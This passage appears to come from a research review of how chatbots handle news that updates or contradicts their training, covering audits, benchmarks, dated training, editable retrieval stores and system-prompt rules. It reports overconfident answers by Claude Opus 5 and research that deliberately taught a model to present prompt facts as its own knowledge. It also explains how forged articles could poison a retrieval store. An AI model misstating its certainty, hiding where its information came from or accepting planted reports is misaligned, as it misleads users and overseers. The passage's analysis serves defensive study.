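Another Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, included true changes. The charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and checked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification. The chatbots often answered accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic questions. Their mistakes included presenting outdated information as current and missing changes to policies or figures.

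TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the project, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek and gives examples of outdated answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old rate as current.

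When the researchers asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models correctly named the 2025 women's European Championship on some days and gave 2022 on others. The chatbots may have searched the web on some days and relied on memory on others. Models that have stored both answers can also alternate between them without searching, since Hossain and colleagues found that a model may prefer an old fact even after learning its replacement. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a company has fixed an error, and this is a reason for caution about Marcus's belief that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT within hours.

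### Judging a claim as the evidence arrives

Auditors of commercial chatbots can't control what a chatbot finds when it searches. LiveFact, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, fixes the evidence in advance and varies only its cutoff date. They collected 737 events from the world section of Google News in November 2025 and built three sets of evidence for each, ending three days before the headline, on the day of the headline, and three days after it.

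OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about the events, split about evenly between real, fake and ambiguous, and people checked them against the evidence. Each of the 18 models in the main comparison then labelled every claim as real, fake or ambiguous, using each set of evidence in turn.

The benchmark marks these answers in two ways. In *classification mode*, the correct label depends on whether the claim turns out to be true, whatever the evidence shows so far. In *inference mode*, it is the label a careful person could justify from the evidence supplied. Suppose a claim says Soto has joined the Mets, and three days before the announcement the only evidence is that several teams want him. The correct label is then "real" in classification mode and "ambiguous" in inference mode.

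Three days before the headline, people could settle only 694 of the 4,392 claims, so "ambiguous" was the correct inference label for 84% of them. By the day of the headline they could settle 2,794, and three days later 2,903. The table gives accuracy in percent for six models and, in the last column, macro F1, the measure from Vladika and colleagues' test. The bottom row gives the calculated score for a program that always answers "ambiguous".

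| Model | Classification, three days before | Classification, three days after | Inference, three days before | Inference F1, three days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.8 | 81.8 | 62.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 71.9 | 82.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 50.2 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 33.5 |
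| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 30.5 |

The best models labelled about 82% of the claims correctly when given evidence from after the event. Most of the improvement had come by the day of the headline, when Qwen3-235B scored 79.8%.

The early inference scores show how a model behaves when it has too little evidence. Llama 3.3 70B was right on only 23.7% of claims, so it failed to answer "ambiguous" for at least 72% of the claims that nobody could yet settle. GPT-5.2 failed to do so for at most 23% of them. ChatGPT made the same kind of error in its answer to Barrett. If it had no news from January, it should have labeled the claim that the United States had captured Maduro "ambiguous", but it chose "fake".

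Xu and colleagues subtract the early classification accuracy from the early inference accuracy and call the difference the *reasoning gap*. They describe models with a large positive gap as aware of uncertainty and models with a negative gap, such as Llama 3.3 70B (−21 points), as overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap (38 points), but it was right on only half of the claims even when the evidence was complete. It may often answer "ambiguous" regardless of the evidence, which would produce the same gap. GPT-5.2 is a better example of a model that waits for evidence, because it did well both before and after the event.

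Xu and colleagues also check whether models rely on what they remember about the people in a story. They replace each name in the claim and the evidence with an invented one, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and ask again. They then multiply the drop in score by the share of verdicts that changed, and by 100, so a 0.05 drop in accuracy with 10% of verdicts changed would give 0.5. A high value suggests that a model was answering from memory of real people, as ChatGPT may have done with Maduro.

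LiveFact provides less evidence than a search engine can. To respect copyright, the dataset keeps only each page's title, source name and publication time, so the models judged headlines instead of articles. Its fake claims appear only in the questions, with no false reports planted in the evidence. A model could therefore score well by trusting every headline, a habit that would have led it to accept Germain's championship.

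## Ways to accept true updates and reject invented ones

Developers can influence how a model handles claims that a fact has changed at four points: when they train it, when a new document enters the collection it searches, when they write its instructions, and when it answers a question. At each point, making a model less likely to reject true updates can easily make it more likely to accept invented ones, and the reverse. For example, the date prompts that Wallat and colleagues tried made models accept more of both.

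### Training on dated text

Training text usually reaches a model without its date. A model trained on both the statement that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and the statement that he plays for the Lakers may end up with little confidence in either. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put the year before every training sentence, as in "year: 2014". Their model learned *P*(*y*|*x*, *t*), the probability of missing words *y* given the surrounding text *x* and the year *t*, instead of the usual *P*(*y*|*x*), so the two statements about James no longer conflicted.

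The researchers started from Google's T5 model and trained it further on news sentences from 2010 to 2018, giving the year of each sentence and hiding a name or date for the model to fill in. They compared it with a model trained on the same sentences without the year, and with nine models each trained on a single year. They tested the models on other news sentences and on TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 queries about facts that change, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2012 and in 2019. The scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with the correct ones, and 100 is perfect.

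| Training method | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the year | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| With the year | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Adding the year raised the TempLAMA score by 1.5 points for the training years and 2.4 points for the two years after them. None of the models could predict a change that happened after 2018, so the 2.4-point gain came from carrying over more of the facts that had stayed the same. The smallest model gained nothing from the year, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, gained 2.1 points.

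An experiment by Dhingra and colleagues bears more directly on change claims. They wrote 86 queries about future years, such as where the Space Needle or the NBA All-Star Game would be in 2022. A sensible model should be less certain about the game, which moves every year, and its uncertainty about the game should grow faster as the year gets later. They measured uncertainty with entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across answers.

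An earlier version of T5, trained on Wikipedia instead of dated news, was equally certain about facts that change often, rarely or never, however far in the future the query was dated. The models trained on news grew less certain as the query dates got later, most of all about the facts that change often. For the model with year labels, certainty about the other facts barely changed until 2022, but then fell even for landmarks. The model without labels also put the three groups in the right order, so much of the benefit may come from training evenly on text from many years. The comparison is rough because it used only 86 hand-written queries.

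A model with better expectations about change has a better estimate of *p*, the chance that a stored fact is out of date. It should require less evidence to accept a new team than a new birthplace, so it would wrongly reject fewer new teams and wrongly accept fewer new birthplaces. It still couldn't tell the Mets paragraph from the White Sox one. Dhingra and colleagues tested only closed-book answers, so their results don't show how the models would have treated a document that contradicted those answers.

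The labels can also be wrong. They record when an article appeared, but an article from 2018 may describe something that happened in 1990. Only about 4% of the sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018. If a website put a new date on an old page, the model would get the wrong year for everything on it.

Year labels also reduced the training needed to bring a model up to date. The researchers took models trained on news through 2018 and continued training them on a mixture of 2019 news and older news. The model without labels learned about 2019 but forgot some facts from earlier years, while the model with labels forgot very little. After 10,000 further steps on an even mixture, the model with labels performed as well as one trained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

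Refreshing a model's training more often could help it both accept true updates and reject invented ones. For a player who changes teams 0.3 times a year on average, the chance of a move since the cutoff is 0.36 after 18 months but only 0.07 after three months. A recently refreshed model has fewer true updates to miss and can check more claims against what it has learned. However, it would also learn any false reports in the new training text.

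### Editing the document store

Developers can also keep a model's documents current without changing the model. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, new articles are added to the collection but outdated ones stay, so a search may return either. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ERASE, a system that edits the old entries whenever a new article arrives.

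ERASE stores short facts instead of whole articles and records the dates on which it judged each fact true or false. Suppose the store contains "Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland" and an article arrives about King Charles III succeeding her. ERASE finds the stored facts that most resemble the article. A language model then decides whether the article supports each fact, has no bearing on it, or makes it false.

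When the article makes a fact false, ERASE records this with the date, and the model tries to rewrite the fact to make it true again, here by naming Charles. Finally, the model breaks the article into separate facts and adds them to the store. The system then answers questions like any other retrieval system.

Earlier benchmarks such as TempLAMA don't include the articles that report each change, so to test ERASE, Li and colleagues collected 1,149 news articles about changes between November 2021 and April 2024 and fed them to the system in order. They also had pairs of language models hold 100 long conversations about invented lives in which jobs, friends and hobbies changed. They report that ERASE beat ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with the model Mixtral and 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B, both on news and on changes stated outright in conversation.

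The conversation results for Mixtral are more mixed. The table shows accuracy in percent, by how often the answer had changed. In the last column, the conversation only implies the change. For example, Bob mentions a new job, and the system has to work out that Jane is no longer his colleague.

| Method | Never changed | Changed once | Changed more than once | Changed once, by implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
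| Ordinary retrieval | 86.0 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 20.9 |
| Short facts without editing | 82.7 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| ERASE | 82.0 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 20.1 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 88.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 43.2 |

ERASE did better than ordinary retrieval on facts that had changed and four points worse on facts that hadn't. Most of that loss came from breaking the text into short facts, since a version that did this without editing them lost 3.3 points. Editing therefore rarely damaged facts that hadn't changed. Editing hardly helped with implied changes, partly because the search often missed the entries that needed it. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt worked best by far, but it used 7,300 tokens per question compared with 1,700. It also stops working when the collection is too large to fit in the prompt, as the news articles were.

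These results show that ERASE reduces false rejections, because fewer outdated facts reach the answering model. They provide little evidence about false acceptances, because crowd workers had confirmed that each news article supported the fact it was meant to report.

When a new article is false, ERASE could do more harm than an ordinary collection. Suppose the store correctly places Soto at the Mets and a forged article puts him at the White Sox. An ordinary collection would keep both, and a search would often return both, giving the answering model a chance to notice the conflict. In ERASE, the editing model can decide that the article supports the stored fact, doesn't affect it or makes it false, but it can't reject the article as wrong. This is update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, which treats every new statement as a change in the world.

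The rule for making a fact false is also broad. It covers articles that only make the fact less likely, so a trade rumour could be enough to remove the Mets as his team. If the model then rewrites the entry, the new version replaces the old one and starts a new history from the date of the forged article. Entries that depend on his team, such as his home stadium, may change too.

Li and colleagues warn that someone could insert false facts that would then spread through the store. They recommend vetting each article and accepting only reliable sources. They also note that people can inspect every edit, which would help reverse a bad one.

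Careful vetting would add little to the system's total token use. Li and colleagues estimate that adding an article takes about 42,000 tokens, and cite figures of 252,000 new websites and 8.5 billion Google searches a day. At that ratio, all the additions use less than a thousandth as many tokens as the questions do, so checks that used ten times as many tokens as the addition itself would increase the total by less than 1%. The decision about an article also affects everyone who later asks about the subject, which is a good reason to use more tokens on it than on any single answer.

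A more cautious store could keep the old fact, record the new one as a report from a named source, and wait for confirmation before removing anything. It would accept fewer false updates but take somewhat longer to accept genuine ones.

### What developers tell their models

A chatbot's developer can instruct it on how to handle claims dated after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the English prompt, includes such instructions. In the version of 9 November 2026, the model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, and the prompt supplies the current date. Without search, Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims" that it can't verify. When asked who currently holds an office, it should give the latest name it knows, mention that this may be out of date and suggest a web search.

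A model that followed this instruction wouldn't have told Barrett that Maduro's capture didn't happen. It also wouldn't have confirmed the capture, so it wouldn't have been wrong if the story had been a hoax.

If a model can't tell genuine updates from fabricated ones, and accepts or rejects every claim, the rate at which it accepts fabricated updates and the rate at which it rejects genuine ones add up to one. If it withholds judgement on a share *w* of the claims, the two rates add up to 1 − *w*. Withholding judgement on 60% of claims would leave a total of 0.4, which the model could divide between the two errors in any proportion. It would also confirm fewer genuine updates, which is why the advice to search matters.

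The instruction doesn't distinguish between kinds of evidence. Read literally, it covers both a user who only asserts that Soto has joined the Mets and a user who pastes in a full news report, although the report deserves more weight. Claude may well treat them differently anyway, since a prompt can't cover every case.

Anthropic also uses the prompt to correct particular facts. One passage explains that the company suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. These events came after the training cutoff, so the prompt tells Claude to confirm them and, where it can search, to check for newer developments. Another passage replaces a closed eating disorder helpline with one that still operates. These updates come from a source the model can trust, but somebody has to write each one by hand. Because a forger could try to imitate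 them, the prompt tells Claude to be cautious about text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic.

The prompt rules out answering some questions from memory. When a parent asks about a dose of children's medicine, Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search, it should give no number from memory and refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This makes sense because a wrong dose does far more harm than a short delay.

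According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of Claude's prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search, so outsiders can't read how it tells Claude to handle conflicting search results. The published prompts don't apply to the API, the interface for software developers, which Full Fact used in its five-month analysis. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these changes, notes that Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the prompts online but doesn't publish prompts for its coding tool, Claude Code.

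The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's intentions for all its models, lists the knowledge cutoff among the facts that a model can usually share with users. This is useful only if the developer tells the model its cutoff, since models often state it wrongly. An entry dated 18 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announces a revision of the document, with clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The distinction between false and unsupported is important here because the news of Maduro's capture was true, although nothing ChatGPT had learned supported it.

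Instructions don't guarantee how a model will behave. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target for its models, not a claim that they already meet it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the document.

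### Checking one report step by step

A model that can search can check a report instead of just withholding judgement. Suppose a model with a cutoff of April 2025 learned that Ruth Adler is chief executive of Harrow Instruments, an invented company. In October 2026, a trade news site reports that Daniel Osei took over on 2 March 2026, when Adler retired. The model can decide how to respond by making five checks and combining the results using the earlier odds calculation. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

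| Check | What the model finds | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a new chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the fact change? | Yes, about 0.15 times a year | – | – |
| How long since the cutoff? | 18 months | – | 0.20 |
| *The trade site's report itself* | *Usually reliable, but not always* | *10* | *0.72* |
| Does it give a date and a transition? | Yes, both | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Do independent sources agree? | A newspaper has interviewed Osei | 10 | 0.96 |
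| Does the old holder's side confirm it? | The company's own site lists Osei | 50 | 0.999 |

When asked whether a fact can change, models answer fairly well. This check mainly protects against false claims about stable facts, although GPT-OSS-120B rarely acted on its own answers about those facts.

**How long has it been since the cutoff?** The developer should give the model both its cutoff date and the current date, as Anthropic does for Claude. This check makes the model reject fewer true updates, but used alone it also makes the model accept more false ones, as the date prompts did.

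**Does the report give a date and a transition?** Most genuine reports include both, but so do forgeries such as KEPo's invented histories, so finding them should hardly raise the model's confidence. The 1.06 in the table comes from assuming that 95% of genuine reports and 90% of forged ones have them. Under the same assumption, the odds that a report is genuine would halve if they were missing.

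The particular date given is more informative. If the report put Osei's appointment in 2023, before the model's cutoff, the model's training data should have mentioned him, at least if the company is well known. The claim would then be a correction of what the model learned and would need much stronger support. A date can also be impossible, as in the forged paragraph about Gaetano.

**Do independent sources agree?** If the newspaper had only repeated the trade site's story, its article would multiply the odds by about 1.1 instead of 10, and the probability would rise only from 0.73 to 0.75. *Whose Facts Win?* found that models are weak at this check. Software could help by grouping near-identical pages before the model reads them, though this wouldn't catch a false story reworded for each site.

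**Does the old holder's side confirm the change?** Adler and her company know whether she has left, and their website is as hard to forge as the Mets' roster. If the site still listed Adler, the model should lower the odds that the claim is true. Dividing them by 10 would bring the probability from 0.96 back to 0.73. A company might take a few days to update its website, so an unchanged page is weaker evidence on the day of the announcement than seven months later. This check can help the model both accept true updates and reject invented ones, but only if the site it reads is not an imitation, like the video that misled Meta AI.

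The model can *assert* the claim when its probability is high enough, for example above 0.95 if a false assertion would be 19 times as bad as a needless hesitation. Here, it could do so after the newspaper's interview. With only the trade site's report, the probability is 0.73, so the model should *attribute* the claim by saying that the site reports Osei's appointment but that the model found no confirmation. This answer is true even if the report is false, and it lets the user check the report.

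If the only evidence were an anonymous post that anyone could have written, the probability would stay near 0.20. The model should then *withhold judgement* on the claim and say that Adler held the position as of April 2025. If the user had asked about the anonymous post, the model could mention it as an unconfirmed rumour.

In the earlier experiments, the filtering step in TREK comes closest to this whole procedure, and its results were mixed. Each added check is another chance to reject a genuine update for lack of confirmation, particularly when the subject is obscure. More checks also take more searches, so they make most sense for claims that a user will act on.

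### Training models to weigh evidence

Developers could also train a model to make these judgements, instead of prompting it through each check. Suppose training gives a model one point for a correct assertion, none for withholding judgement and −*c* points for a false assertion. Asserting a claim then has a positive expected score only when the claim's probability is above *c*/(*c* + 1), so with a penalty of 3, the model learns to assert claims above 0.75. If the scoring didn't allow for withholding judgement, the model would have to guess even when it knew nothing.

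If every training document is genuine, the model learns to believe all documents. If half are forgeries indistinguishable from the rest, it learns that a report has a 0.5 probability of being true and, with a penalty of 3, to withhold judgement on every one. In a company where 97% of documents are accurate, it would then withhold judgement on many updates it should have accepted. Training on such examples alone only shifts the balance between accepting invented updates and failing to accept true ones.

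To make a model better at both accepting true updates and rejecting invented ones, the training examples have to include who published each report and what other sources contain. Paragraphs like those in WikiRecentChanges would mostly teach a model to spot the mistakes of the language model that wrote them. TREK's forged pages come with sources, but their domain names are too absurd to teach a model much about real forgeries.

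Training a model to judge documents in general may not be enough to make it notice outdated ones. Li and colleagues tested Self-RAG, a method in which a Llama 2 model critiques the passages it retrieves. It answered 36.8% of the news questions correctly after the full series of articles, and 47.9% when ERASE had edited the store first, so the critique evidently left many outdated facts in use. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models decline to answer when the retrieved sources conflict or are out of date. This reduces false assertions, but a model would still accept a forged page if no other source contradicted it.

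Training might also accidentally teach a model to present facts from the prompt as its own knowledge, if it rewards fluent, confident answers regardless of where the information came from. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately taught a model to do this.

Good training examples are also hard to collect. To practise on genuine updates, a model needs changes that happened after its training cutoff, but it learns those changes by training on them. The developer then needs newer changes to test whether the model has learned to judge reports or has only memorised the answers. Invented companies avoid this problem because the model has never read about them, but it also has no old answer for the report to replace unless the developer first trains it on one.
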